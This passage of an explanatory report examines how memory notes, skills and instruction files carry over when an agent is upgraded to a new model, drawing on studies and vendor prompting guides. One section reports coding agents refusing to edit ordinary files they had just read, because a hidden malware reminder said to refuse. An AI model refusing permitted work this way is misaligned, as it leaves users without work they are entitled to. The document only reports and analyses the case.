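| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.73 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.18 | 100.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.73 | Gemini 3 Flash | 93.12 | 100.4% |

The harness accounts for some of this success. In Fu and colleagues' system, every statement in the notes links to the original conversation, and the reader can follow the link. When they blocked access to the originals in a separate test with GPT-6 Luna, accuracy fell from 88.96% to 80.32%. Huang and colleagues' system guides the writer closely but doesn't show the reader the original conversation. A program works out what phrases like "last Friday" refer to before the model sees the text, and the model then writes one memory for each fact, with the context needed to understand it.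 Like the fixed schema, these steps limit the harm careless writing can do.

Better writers probably account for some of it too. If the loss arises mainly in the writing, as Goyal and Ray found, it should shrink once all the writers record nearly everything that matters. Some newer systems still lose facts, though. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the entire memory store from each of seven other systems, to rule out search failures. On questions about single facts, the model did worse with every store than with the plain conversation, either because facts were missing or because the stores were hard to use.

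### Notes that give advice

All of these tests ask for facts. Notes can also contain advice on how to approach a problem, and Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, found that such advice can do harm when it comes from another model. Their agents solved mathematics and programming problems with the help of notes distilled from earlier attempts. The notes came either from the agent's own attempts or from those of the larger Qwen2.5-32B. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

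| Reader | No notes (%) | Own notes (%) | Notes from Qwen2.5-32B (%) | MemCollab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1 | 59.8 | 55.0 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7 | 45.6 | 36.3 | 53.9 |

Retained performance was 92% for the small Qwen model and 80% for Llama, and both did worse with the larger model's notes than with no notes. Goyal and Ray's Llama, by contrast, improved with notes from a better writer. A method that works for a large model may be too difficult for a small one, whereas a deadline is equally useful to any model that can read it.

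Chang and colleagues attribute this to notes mixing knowledge about the task with the habits and preferences of the model that wrote them. Their remedy, MemCollab, has different models attempt the same problem. A model then compares a preferred attempt, normally a correct one, with the others and writes down what to do and what to avoid. An agent facing a new problem receives advice on that type of problem, drawn from comparisons in which its own model took part. The last column of the table shows the result.

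The improvement is large, but it doesn't establish that the writing model's habits caused the problem, because MemCollab also adds descriptions of mistakes, some of them made by the reading model. The small Qwen model averaged 67.5% when it learned only from comparisons among its own attempts, so most of its gain came from comparing attempts. The same procedure gave only 45.0% for Llama, so the other model's attempts did matter there.

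### Rewording notes for a new reader

If a model's notes suit that model best, translating them for the next one might help. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to do this. The first tidies up the notes, and the second rewrites them for the model that will read them, using a short profile of that model.

In a test of the idea, seven models wrote notes for themselves and for each other, then answered questions that require combining several facts. The F1 score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Without translation, models scored higher when they read their own notes than when they read another model's, by 13.7 points on one dataset and 25.9 on another. With translation, this advantage disappeared, and the average score rose from 29.7 to 57.3 on the first dataset and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the second.

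Goyal and Ray tried something similar, and it did not help. Moving notes from Llama to Qwen had lowered accuracy, and when Qwen rewrote those notes in its own style, accuracy fell by 1.2 points instead of recovering. When Llama rewrote Qwen's notes, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, though that attempt covered only 42% of the intended notes, and Llama dropped exact codes in 46% of its rewrites. If unfamiliar wording had been the main problem, at least the first attempt should have helped.

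An example in Yang and colleagues' paper suggests that their translation worked better because it filled in missing facts, which a change of style can't do. The question is which of two films has the younger director. The original note gives one director's birth year and marks the other as missing and needing to be looked up. The translated note contains both years, because the tidying model also had access to the retrieved evidence. Removing the tidying step also lowered the F1 score on the HotpotQA dataset from 65.8 to 45.5, whereas removing the step that adapts the text to the reader lowered it only to 60.4.

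Yang and colleagues have some evidence that wording matters. When they had a model reword the same memory in several ways, the answers changed for 21% to 71% of the questions, depending on the dataset. But their automatic check accepted any rewording that kept at least a quarter of the key terms, so some versions may also have lost facts. Their strongest evidence is that HotpotQA scores fell to 46.0 when all models shared one profile, which suggests that some tailoring to the model is useful.

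The advantage a model gets from reading its own notes is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on 34 questions per dataset, and Fu and colleagues found no consistent advantage with 1,540 questions. The seven models include three generations of OpenAI's small models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini, which is about as close as any of these experiments comes to a real upgrade. But the reported averages combine those pairs of models with pairs from different companies.

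The tool library's owner therefore has little reason to ask B to reword A's factual notes. If the old transcripts still exist, it makes more sense to have B write a second set of notes from them. The owner could then ask B the same 20 questions with each set. In Goyal and Ray's data, a score on 20 questions differed from the score on the other 140 by about 10 points on average. Such a test would reveal a disastrous set of notes, but it could easily miss a loss as large as Qwen's 13 points.

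## Portability of skills

The tool library also has the skill that model A wrote for publishing the catalogue. As with notes, model B may do better with this skill than without it, but worse than with a skill it wrote itself. Researchers often say that skills transfer between models after testing only whether a model does better with the skill than without it.

### The share of the possible gain

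*SkillRevise* reports both comparisons for 57 tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote all the skills. For each task it wrote a first draft, watched a particular model use it, revised it up to three times in response to that model's failures, and kept the best version. A model's "own" skill is therefore one that GPT-5.5 fitted to that model. The inherited skill is the one GPT-5.5 had fitted to itself. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

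| Reader | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Own revised skill | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 25% |

Opus solved 25 more tasks with its own skills than with none, and 17 more with GPT-5.5's skills, which is 68% of the gain from its own. This percentage is calculated like the ratio for memory notes, but the baseline is the score with no skill instead of the score from guessing. It is negative if the inherited skill lowers B's score, and it means little if B's own skill barely helps.

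All four models did better with GPT-5.5's skills than with none, and better still with their own. Kimi, though, gained less than a fifth as much from GPT-5.5's skills as from its own.

The researchers chose these 57 tasks because GPT-5.5 had succeeded on them, so every inherited skill had already worked for one model. This selection bias probably changes the share very little. Across all 86 SkillsBench tasks they used, Opus solved 16 without a skill and 44 with its own. If the 57 tasks come from that set, as the matching counts of 16 suggest, Opus solved only three of the other 29 even with its own skills. Even if GPT-5.5's skills had failed on all 29, the share would still be 17 of 28, or 61%.

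The experiment also favours the models' own skills because a model could try up to four versions of its own skill on a task, and needed only one success, but had a single attempt with the inherited skill. Part of the gap between 33 and 41 may come from the extra attempts. The inherited skills were also used in a different harness, since GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the other models in Claude Code.

Some papers measure transfer in a way that can hide harm. *SkillAdam* (2026) divides a model's score with a skill by the score of the model the skill was made for, and calls the result retention. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 73.1% of the time without a skill and 66.4% of the time with one that the SkillOpt method had produced for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 87.3% with the same skill, so retention was 76.1%, which does not show that the skill lowered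 GPT-5.4 mini's success rate.

### A good fit or a better writer

*SkillRevise* tested skills on the same tasks GPT-5.5 had used to revise them. *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used separate tasks for revision and testing. In each of its skill libraries, one skill applies to every task, and a router adds a specialised skill for each type of task. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and revised each library based on one model's failures. The researchers then swapped the finished libraries among Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-4B and tested them on ALFWorld, question answering from search results, and spreadsheet editing.

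In all 18 swaps, the model did better with a skill library made for another model than with no skill, but not as well as with the library made for it. The swapped libraries gave 32% to 93% of the gain that the model got from the library made for it, with a median of 72%.

In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own skills. GPT-5.2 passed 29.6% of SkillsBench tasks without a skill, 65.0% with skills written by Opus 4.6 and 69.8% with skills it had written itself, so Opus's skills gave it 88% of the gain it got from its own. Five other models gained between 36 and 44 percentage points from Opus's skills. Those five didn't write their own skills, so we can't calculate the same share for them. *CoEvoSkills* also developed each skill on the task later used to test it, and told the model writing the skill whether it had passed the hidden tests. Such a skill may contain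 much of a worked solution, which would help almost any model that read it.

*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, reports a more mixed result. Models wrote skills from practice tasks, kept an edit only if it raised the score on a separate set, and were then tested on new tasks. The harness put the full text of the skills into the prompt, so no model could fail because it hadn't opened one. Five models tried skills from up to three sources on five benchmarks. Inherited skills gave better results than no skill in 49 of 56 cases. In the 54 cases that also allowed a comparison with skills the model had written itself, the inherited skills were better in 23, equal in 3 and worse in 28.

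Feng and colleagues found no such wins in 18 attempts, probably because one strong model wrote all of their libraries. A reader's own library therefore differed from an inherited one mainly in being fitted to that reader. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, each reader wrote its own skills, so a poor writer could gain by inheriting a better writer's work, as Llama did when it received Qwen's notes.

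Smaller models sometimes write better skills than larger ones. Gemma 4 31B scored 56.7% on a mathematics benchmark with its own skills and 73.1% with skills written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, did better with inherited skills in only one of eight cases. A model that replaces a weaker predecessor is more likely to get results like Gemini's than like Gemma's.

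### Workarounds that hold back a better model

The worst result in Tang and colleagues' data involves a skill for editing spreadsheets that Qwen3.5-4B had written. Here it is beside one by Qwen3.6-27B, with the readers in order of their scores without a skill:

| Reader | No skill (%) | Qwen3.5-4B's skill (%) | Qwen3.6-27B's skill (%) | Own skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 21.1 |
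| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

The skill written by the small model raised that model's own score by 6.5 points. It barely changed the scores of the two larger Qwen models, and it lowered Gemma's score by 11 points and Gemini's by 32. The effect was worse for models that were already better at spreadsheets.

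The researchers examined the errors and found that the skill contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as instructions to use single-line Python commands and rules for converting strings. These spared the small model some failed commands, but they kept Gemini from writing one script that did the whole job. The skill also split diagnosis into many separate checks, so Gemini could run out of steps before it finished. Entry 4 in the tool library's instruction file, which makes the agent stop after every third file, is the same kind of workaround.

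Skills written by a stronger model can also harm a weaker model that uses them. In *SkillCommit*, He and Yang (2026) compared several methods of making skills, using cipher puzzles among other tasks. On the puzzles, the skills that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote with one method, SkillCAT, lowered its own score slightly, from 76.0% to 73.3%, but cut the score of the smaller and older Qwen3.5-9B from 65.3% to 18.7%. Testing the skills only on the model that wrote them would have given little warning of the larger drop.

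He and Yang's own method raised the smaller model's score on the puzzles to 84.0%. It first writes a narrow fix for one failed task. It combines several fixes into a general skill only if they work on each other's tasks and rest on the same idea. The skill is kept only if it still solves every task it came from. Each general skill states when to use it and when not to. All the trials ran on a single model, so they can't guarantee that a skill will work on another, but they remove advice that worked only once.

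### Parameters, procedures and code

Researchers usually credit clear parameters, a general procedure and executable code with making a skill useful to a model it wasn't written for, but few experiments measure the effect of each feature separately.

A program can analyse any repository if it takes the repository's name as a parameter, a value filled in at each use, rather than having one name written into it. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) had four models save successful sequences of tool calls as small programs, then gave each model's programs to all four models for use on eight hard tasks. With programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, all four models completed every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With programs by MiniMax M2.1, the change in token use ranged from an 18% decrease to a 48% increase.

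Chen and colleagues credit Claude's clear parameters, but they didn't test that feature separately. Their results do show that token savings depend on the model using the programs as well as the model that wrote them. Claude used 69.2% fewer tokens with programs written by Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini used only 14.8% fewer with the same programs.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what a general procedure is. Suppose that in one ALFWorld run the agent opens two drawers, tries a desk and a bed, and takes a book. In another it tries two shelves and two drawers and takes a mug. The actions differ, but the procedure is the same. The agent goes to each place in turn, opens it if it can be opened, and stops when it finds the object. The method has GPT-4o rewrite records of successful runs as programs, cut these into subtasks and group the subtasks that share a structure.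 The method then writes one Python function for each group, with the object and the places as parameters, and tests the function on further tasks.

With five functions, GPT-4o succeeded on 99.3% of new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 96.3% without any. Skipping the grouping and making skills from each record separately produced 43 overlapping skills, and success fell to 53.0%. Leaving the general procedures in prose gave a success rate of 97.0%, only three tasks out of 134 below the full method.

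For GPT-4o, then, a skill's generality mattered far more than whether it was written as code. Code may matter more when a different model uses the skill. A model following a prose skill has to carry out every step itself, whereas a model calling a function only has to pick the right one and fill in the parameters. The function then runs the same way whichever model calls it. This argument seems good, but none of these experiments tested it by giving a new model the same skill as both prose and code. Code is clearly not enough on its own, since MiniMax's skills were also programs.

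Skills written in prose can also be general. In one *SkillRevise* task, the agent had to speed up a shopping site until its checkout took no more than 800 milliseconds. With the first draft of the skill, which was too literal and had no fallback, the checkout still took 916 milliseconds. The revised skill gave advice that doesn't depend on any quirk of GPT-5.5: measure where the delay is, make the smallest change that would remove it, and rerun the speed test before the other tests. With the revised skill, the agent passed.

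### Whether stronger readers gain less

We might expect skills to matter less as models improve. Suppose a model succeeds with probability *s*<sub>0</sub> without a skill, and the skill repairs a fraction *u* of its failures without causing new ones. Then

gain = *u*(1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>)

A stronger model has fewer failures to repair, so 1 − *s*<sub>0</sub> is smaller. It may also use the procedure already without being given it, which lowers *u*, but it may be better at carrying out a long procedure, which raises *u*. The formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

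Gains shrink most clearly on tasks that strong models have nearly mastered. With GPT-4o's functions, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 54.5% to 98.5% on ALFWorld, while the stronger GPT-5-chat rose from 91.0% to the same 98.5%. Feng and colleagues built libraries for five models. Opus 4.6 had the highest scores of the five and gained the least from its own library, an average of 14.9 points compared with 17.3 to 23.8 for the others. SkillsBench also found a smaller gain for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7, though the difference was within the margin of error.

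Tang and colleagues found the opposite within the Qwen family, where larger models gained more from skills. Average gains from a model's own skills rose from 12.3 points for the 4B model to 17.5 for the 9B and 23.9 for the 27B. Some of that difference could be because larger models wrote better skills, but the pattern also held when all three used the same spreadsheet skill, written by Qwen3.6-27B. They gained 18.4, 26.2 and 40.9 points, respectively. A skill that Qwen3.5-4B wrote for searching long documents lowered that model's score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model tended to lose track of the search steps in the long text, while the large one could follow them.

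The *SkillRevise* results show how much *u* can vary. Opus and Kimi each solved 16 of the 57 tasks unaided, so they had equal room to improve. With the same skills from GPT-5.5, Opus solved 17 more tasks and Kimi solved 3 more.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Opus 4.6's skills reduced the failures of Mistral Large 3, the weakest reader, by about 40% and those of GPT-5.2, the strongest, by about 50%. GPT-5.2 had fewer failures to begin with, so the gains were similar, at 38 points for Mistral Large 3 and 35 for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues report that models with higher success rates also saved more turns by reusing skills, but the correlation of 0.53 is based on eight models and could easily be chance.

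Gains from a skill tend to shrink when the new model can already do nearly all of the work, and may well grow when the work is still hard for it. This is a reason not to delete a skill just because it did nothing for the old model. The larger model gained more than ten points from the skill for long documents, which had not helped the smaller one.

### From an older model to its successor

Many of these transfers are between companies, and some go from a newer model to an older one. An upgrade goes from an older model to a newer one, usually from the same company. The transfer most like an upgrade is in *SKILL-DISCO*, where Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o's functions, unchanged, to two GPT-5 models.

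| Reader | Benchmark | No skill (%) | GPT-4o's functions (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | ALFWorld | 91.0 | 98.5 | 4.7 → 3.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | ALFWorld | 91.8 | 98.5 | 4.9 → 3.3 |
| GPT-5-chat | WebArena | 32.5 | 37.0 | 5.3 → 4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | WebArena | 32.5 | 33.7 | 5.4 → 4.8 |

The old skill library was still useful to a new generation of models. Both models needed fewer turns on both benchmarks, and three of the four gains were larger than GPT-5-mini's gain on WebArena, which consists of tasks on working copies of websites. That gain amounts to about five tasks out of 406 and may be noise.

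Guo and colleagues didn't have a GPT-5 model build its own library, so we can't calculate what share of the possible gain the inherited library provided. For ALFWorld, we can set a lower limit. GPT-5-chat failed on 12 of the 134 tasks without the inherited functions and on 2 with them. A library of its own could have fixed at most 12 failures, so the inherited one provided at least 10/12, or 83%, of the possible gain. WebArena leaves too much room for improvement to give a useful limit.

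Tang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues transferred skills from an older Qwen generation to a newer one, and also included the newer model's own skills. The newer model was Qwen3.6-27B for Tang and colleagues and Qwen3.5-4B for Feng and colleagues.

| From → to | Tasks | No skill (%) | Inherited (%) | Own (%) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.6-27B | Mathematics | 33.9 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 103% |
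| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.6-27B | Web search | 27.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.6-27B | Long documents | 42.1 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.6-27B | ALFWorld | 52.8 | 72.1 | 77.6 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.6-27B | Spreadsheets | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B → Qwen3.5-4B | ALFWorld | 32.1 | 82.1 | 88.1 | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B → Qwen3.5-4B | Search results | 68.2 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 71% |
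| Qwen3-32B → Qwen3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 9.6 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 93% |

In seven of the eight cases, the new model got at least 71% of the possible gain. This is encouraging for anyone about to upgrade, but neither pair of models represents a typical upgrade. Qwen3.6-27B is almost seven times the size of the model it replaces, and Qwen3.5-4B is much smaller than the model it replaces.

Skill libraries do not reliably transfer better between models from the same family, though a successor may share its predecessor's habits. Qwen3.5-4B gained more from Qwen3-32B's libraries than from those made for Opus 4.6 on all three benchmarks, but Qwen3-32B gained more from Opus's libraries than from Qwen3.5-4B's on two of the three.

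An owner would most easily miss the problem with the spreadsheet skill that did not help Qwen3.6-27B. Tests with and without it would have shown scores of 40.6% and 40.8%, and the owner would reasonably have concluded that the skill was harmless. But the model scored 81.7% with a skill of its own. The tool library's owner should therefore try the catalogue job three ways: without a skill, with A's skill, and with a new one that B has written and revised after some practice.

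## Changed reading: the same words under a new model

Suppose model B takes far longer than model A did to correct a spelling mistake on the tool library's website. If somebody edited the instruction file last week, the edit may be the cause. But if the file is identical, B may be responding to it differently, because an upgrade can change the effect of a line that nobody has edited.

We can write the effect of a single entry *i* in the same way as the contribution of a whole file:

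*e*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*i*) = the average over tasks of *s*(*θ*, *h*(*F*, *x*)) − *s*(*θ*, *h*(*F* without *i*, *x*))

The reading of an entry has changed if *e*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *e*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) differ while the entry and the harness stay the same. As before, *s* can stand for success, cost or some feature of how the agent works. Detecting a changed reading requires running both models with and without the entry, because the file's edit history shows only changes to the text.

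An entry's effect can change because the new model no longer needs it or applies it more widely than the owner meant, or because the entry relied on something that was true only of the old model.

### Instructions the new model doesn't need

The context resets that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the best-documented example, although they were part of a harness and not a line in a file. An engineer at Anthropic explains that summarising the earlier conversation didn't stop the model from wrapping up too soon, because the same agent carried on from the summary instead of starting afresh. So the harness cleared the whole context, started a new agent and gave it a structured handover with the state of the work and the next steps. This solved the problem but used more tokens and slowed the work down. With Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped the resets and ran the whole job as one continuous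 session.

The engineer first tried to simplify the rest of the harness with a radical cut, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the agent no longer had to work on one feature at a time, but it still needed a separate planning step because it built applications with fewer features without one. A second agent that tested the finished work was still worth running on tasks at the edge of what Opus 4.6 could do, but not on easier ones. An instruction can therefore be useful for some of a model's tasks and unnecessary for others.

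Unnecessary instructions can also do harm. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete lines such as "include a final verification step", because Opus 5 checks its work without being told to and checks too much when given the instruction. Anthropic says deleting the line saves tokens with no loss of quality.

An instruction that one model doesn't need may be useful again for another. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session or cuts its work short, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. This looks like a milder form of the habit that disappeared in Opus 4.5. The guide also recommends explicit instructions for self-checking on long runs, which is nearly the opposite of the advice for Opus 5.

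### Instructions a literal reader applies too widely

People often leave out exceptions that seem obvious, and a model that follows the wording more closely may not supply them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a code review prompt, written for an earlier model, that says to "only report high-severity issues". Opus 4.8 may investigate the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges to be below high severity. Recall, the share of real bugs that the review reports, can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. A team that looked only at recall would conclude that the upgrade had made the reviewer worse. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding with an estimate of its severity, and filtering them in a separate step.

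Anthropic's own text may have caused a more disruptive case. According to Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, Claude Code added a hidden reminder to every file an agent read. It told the agent to check whether the file was malware and ended "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." That last sentence makes sense only for malware but doesn't state that condition. After Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, users complained that agents refused to edit ordinary files they had just read. In one report, three of five agents working on the same change refused.

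Rentier Digital attributes the refusals to Opus 4.7 not inferring the missing condition, as Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and it can't fully explain the refusals, because two of the five agents finished their work and developers had marked an earlier report of the same bug as fixed in February, before Opus 4.7 existed. The wording was still risky, and the suggested repair is sensible whatever caused the refusals. It puts the condition before the action, as in "If the file appears to be malware, refuse to edit it."

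Emphasis can have a similar effect. Developers used to write lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because older models often underused their tools. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to such text and may use the tool too often, so Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead.

A model that reads literally can also apply an instruction too narrowly. Opus 4.8 doesn't carry an instruction over from one item to the next unless told to. If the owner describes a format for the first section of a document and expects the rest to match, the model may use that format only there.

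### Instructions that rely on the old model's habits

Some instructions work only because of an unstated setting or habit. Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" and skips the reasoning it would otherwise do before answering. A developer who relies on this might reasonably set a low limit on output tokens, which covers both the reasoning and the answer. In tests for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, such lines didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, so the new model can use up the whole limit before it starts the answer.

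Another example is a skill that asks the agent to explain its internal reasoning in its reply. On Fable 5, this can trigger a safeguard against extracting the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that such instructions cause more requests to fall back to Opus 4.8, so the older model may do some of the work even after the owner has upgraded.

In a simpler case, OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.5 is to drop the current date from prompts, because the model already has it. OpenAI also recommends giving fewer step-by-step instructions and letting the model choose how to do the task, unless the product requires a particular method.

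### The 80% cut to Claude Code's prompt

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported a much larger deletion. The company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

The old prompt had the instruction to "default to writing no comments" in code. It also banned long comment blocks, and planning documents that the user hadn't asked for. The new prompt has "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" instead, and lists comments among the things to match. Anthropic knew that the old rule was sometimes wrong, since complicated code may need a long comment, but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. In transcripts of their own work, Anthropic's staff also found requests that contained both an instruction to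 add documentation as appropriate and another to write no comments.

Anthropic had begun softening the prompt's style rules earlier. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares versions from before and after the release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" became "A concise response is generally less than 4 lines". But Anthropic also added rules about mistakes that are hard to undo. For Git, the program that records changes to code, a single ban on changing its settings grew into a list that also covered skipping safety checks and overwriting the main copy of a project.

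"No measurable loss" depends on what Anthropic measured. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that the team's tests of prompt changes mainly check whether the model can fix a bug and pass the code's tests when given a complete description of the task. The team was still building tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping to ask whether to continue, so it could have missed a change that made such habits worse.

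Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and verification into skills, and left the instructions for using each tool to that tool's description. Part of the 80% it removed is therefore still available to the model, but not at the start of every session.

According to a copy of the changelog in *Compare Versions*, Anthropic made the short prompt the default when it released Opus 4.8, but Haiku, Sonnet, and Opus 4.7 and earlier still receive the full prompt. The team evidently believes that the same text helps some models more than others. Anthropic gives no results from running an older model with the short prompt, which would test this directly.

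In guidance for GPT-5.6 quoted by Willison, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of internal tests.

We can't infer from these results how much of an agent's own files an owner could delete. Anthropic's staff wrote the system prompt, a designated person approves each change, and the same text has to serve every user on every project. It therefore consists mostly of general advice on how to work, which a better model is likely to need less. A project's instruction file and memory notes contain more facts about that project. Agent-written skills are more like the system prompt, since they often contain workarounds, like the spreadsheet skill that held back Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse, but it gives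 no figures.

### Searching files for outdated instructions

Claude Code added an audit command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, in version 2.1.283 in September 2026. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code now audits your instructions for old prompting habits*, notes that the audit covers skills, agents and commands as well as instruction files, and that the changelog doesn't list the patterns the audit looks for. Vonk found a list in the guide for a similar, older command and assumes the new one uses the same rules.

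The guide covers emphatic capitals, appeals such as "Do not be lazy", long lists of prohibitions, and step-by-step scripts for decisions that need judgement. It also covers accounts of past incidents and permanent rules based on one session's mistake. Agents seem especially likely to write the last two, because they often make notes just after something has gone wrong. According to the guide, a prohibition may cause a mistake that the model would not otherwise have made.

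The audit should leave unchanged facts about the environment or the audience, the reasons behind rules, and bans on mistakes the current model still makes. If it finds nothing outdated, it should make no edits.

Vonk's own instruction files come to 9,715 words and load in every session. They contain no lines with emphatic capitals, but 38 with prohibitions and 48 with a date from 2026, including some in commands. Deleting the history isn't straightforward, because some of it is still useful. For example, one rule records that the alternative text for images went missing on 13 August. The date no longer matters, but the agent needs to know in the next session which field disappeared.

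The audit can only suggest that an entry is outdated. The guide warns that asking a model whether it needs an instruction doesn't measure anything. It recommends testing the model's behaviour before and after each change, and repeating the audit with each new model. Vonk objects that the company selling the models decides what counts as outdated, and that files tuned for Claude may work less well with other companies' models.

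### Measurements of prompts moved between models

The vendors base their advice largely on internal tests and publish few details. Outside researchers have measured how prompts perform when moved between models. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt engineered for one model often does substantially worse on a second model than a prompt optimised for the second. This is the same comparison as between inherited and own state, but with prompts instead of notes or skills.

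For each of a small set of practice tasks, their method refines one prompt for the old model and another for the new one, testing and revising them in turn. It then learns from these pairs how to convert the old model's prompts into ones that suit the new model. After that, it can convert a prompt for a task it hasn't seen without optimising from scratch. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy for single agents and groups of agents.

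*Surrogate Fidelity (2026)* tested whether inherited prompts help by giving each of 11 models the system prompts optimised for the others. On 400 questions from ANLI, a benchmark on whether one statement follows from another, accuracy averaged 1.4% below what the same model achieved with its baseline prompt. A prompt that corrects one model's typical errors generally doesn't correct another's. The results also depended on the direction of the transfer, as they did when Llama and Qwen used each other's notes.

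*How Much Prompt Is Enough? (2026)* found much better transfer with a different kind of prompt. It cut the worked examples in a prompt to the minimum that a given model needed, then ran the shortened prompt ten times on each of the six models tested. The shortened prompts usually worked on the other models too. The one complete failure was a prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b, which worked on none of the other five models when the randomness setting was zero.

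The two results are compatible. Any model can use a worked example, because it shows what the answer should look like, but advice on avoiding a particular error helps only a model that makes that error. In a related finding, *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transferred reliably, while those that enforce an output format or use one provider's formatting needed adapting.

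How far a file shapes behaviour also varies between models. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers moved an agent's stored state among GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek and measured how often it complied after being pressured. The rates differed by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points between models, but all three already complied more than 93% of the time, which left little room for large differences. Gemma's behaviour tended to follow the state it inherited, while GLM's stayed closer to how it behaved without any inherited state.

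A model and its successor from the same company may differ less than these models do. Anthropic states that Opus 4.8 works well with prompts written for Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 with those written for Opus 4.8. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic expects Fable 5 prompts to perform well without changes. If that is right, an upgrade will usually affect a few lines of a file, and the rest will work as before.

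### The tool library's entries under model B

The slow spelling correction probably comes from entry 2, which requires `make test` before every commit. Model A skipped the tests when it had changed only a word or two. Model B takes "every" literally, so it starts the fake barcode scanner and runs all the tests. The owner can fix this by limiting the rule to commits that change what the program does.

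Entry 5 could cause a similar problem. It specifies British spelling in everything borrowers see, which includes manufacturers' product names. A model that applies this literally might rename an "Aluminum Pro" ladder "Aluminium Pro". The owner never thought to exempt names because A had always left them alone.

Entry 4, with its forced restarts, is the one that B no longer needs.

Under entry 9, the agent must ask before adding a dependency. This worked when A ran in short sessions and the owner was there to answer. B can work through the night, when a question may go unanswered until morning. Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 includes a reminder for this situation, which tells the model that nobody is watching and that a question will block the work. The owner still wants a say in new dependencies, so the entry should stay, with an added sentence on what to do until someone answers.

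Entry 8, by contrast, can become stale without any change in how a model reads it. If the mail provider shuts down version 2 of its service, the instruction will be wrong for both A and B.

Testing is a poor way to decide whether entry 6, the ban on writing to the live database, is still needed. Suppose B would write to the database in one task out of 100 without the ban. Twenty trial tasks would then pass without incident about 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>), and the owner might wrongly delete the line. Keeping it adds eight words to each session, and a single mistake could destroy the loan records.

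### Do better models simply need fewer instructions?

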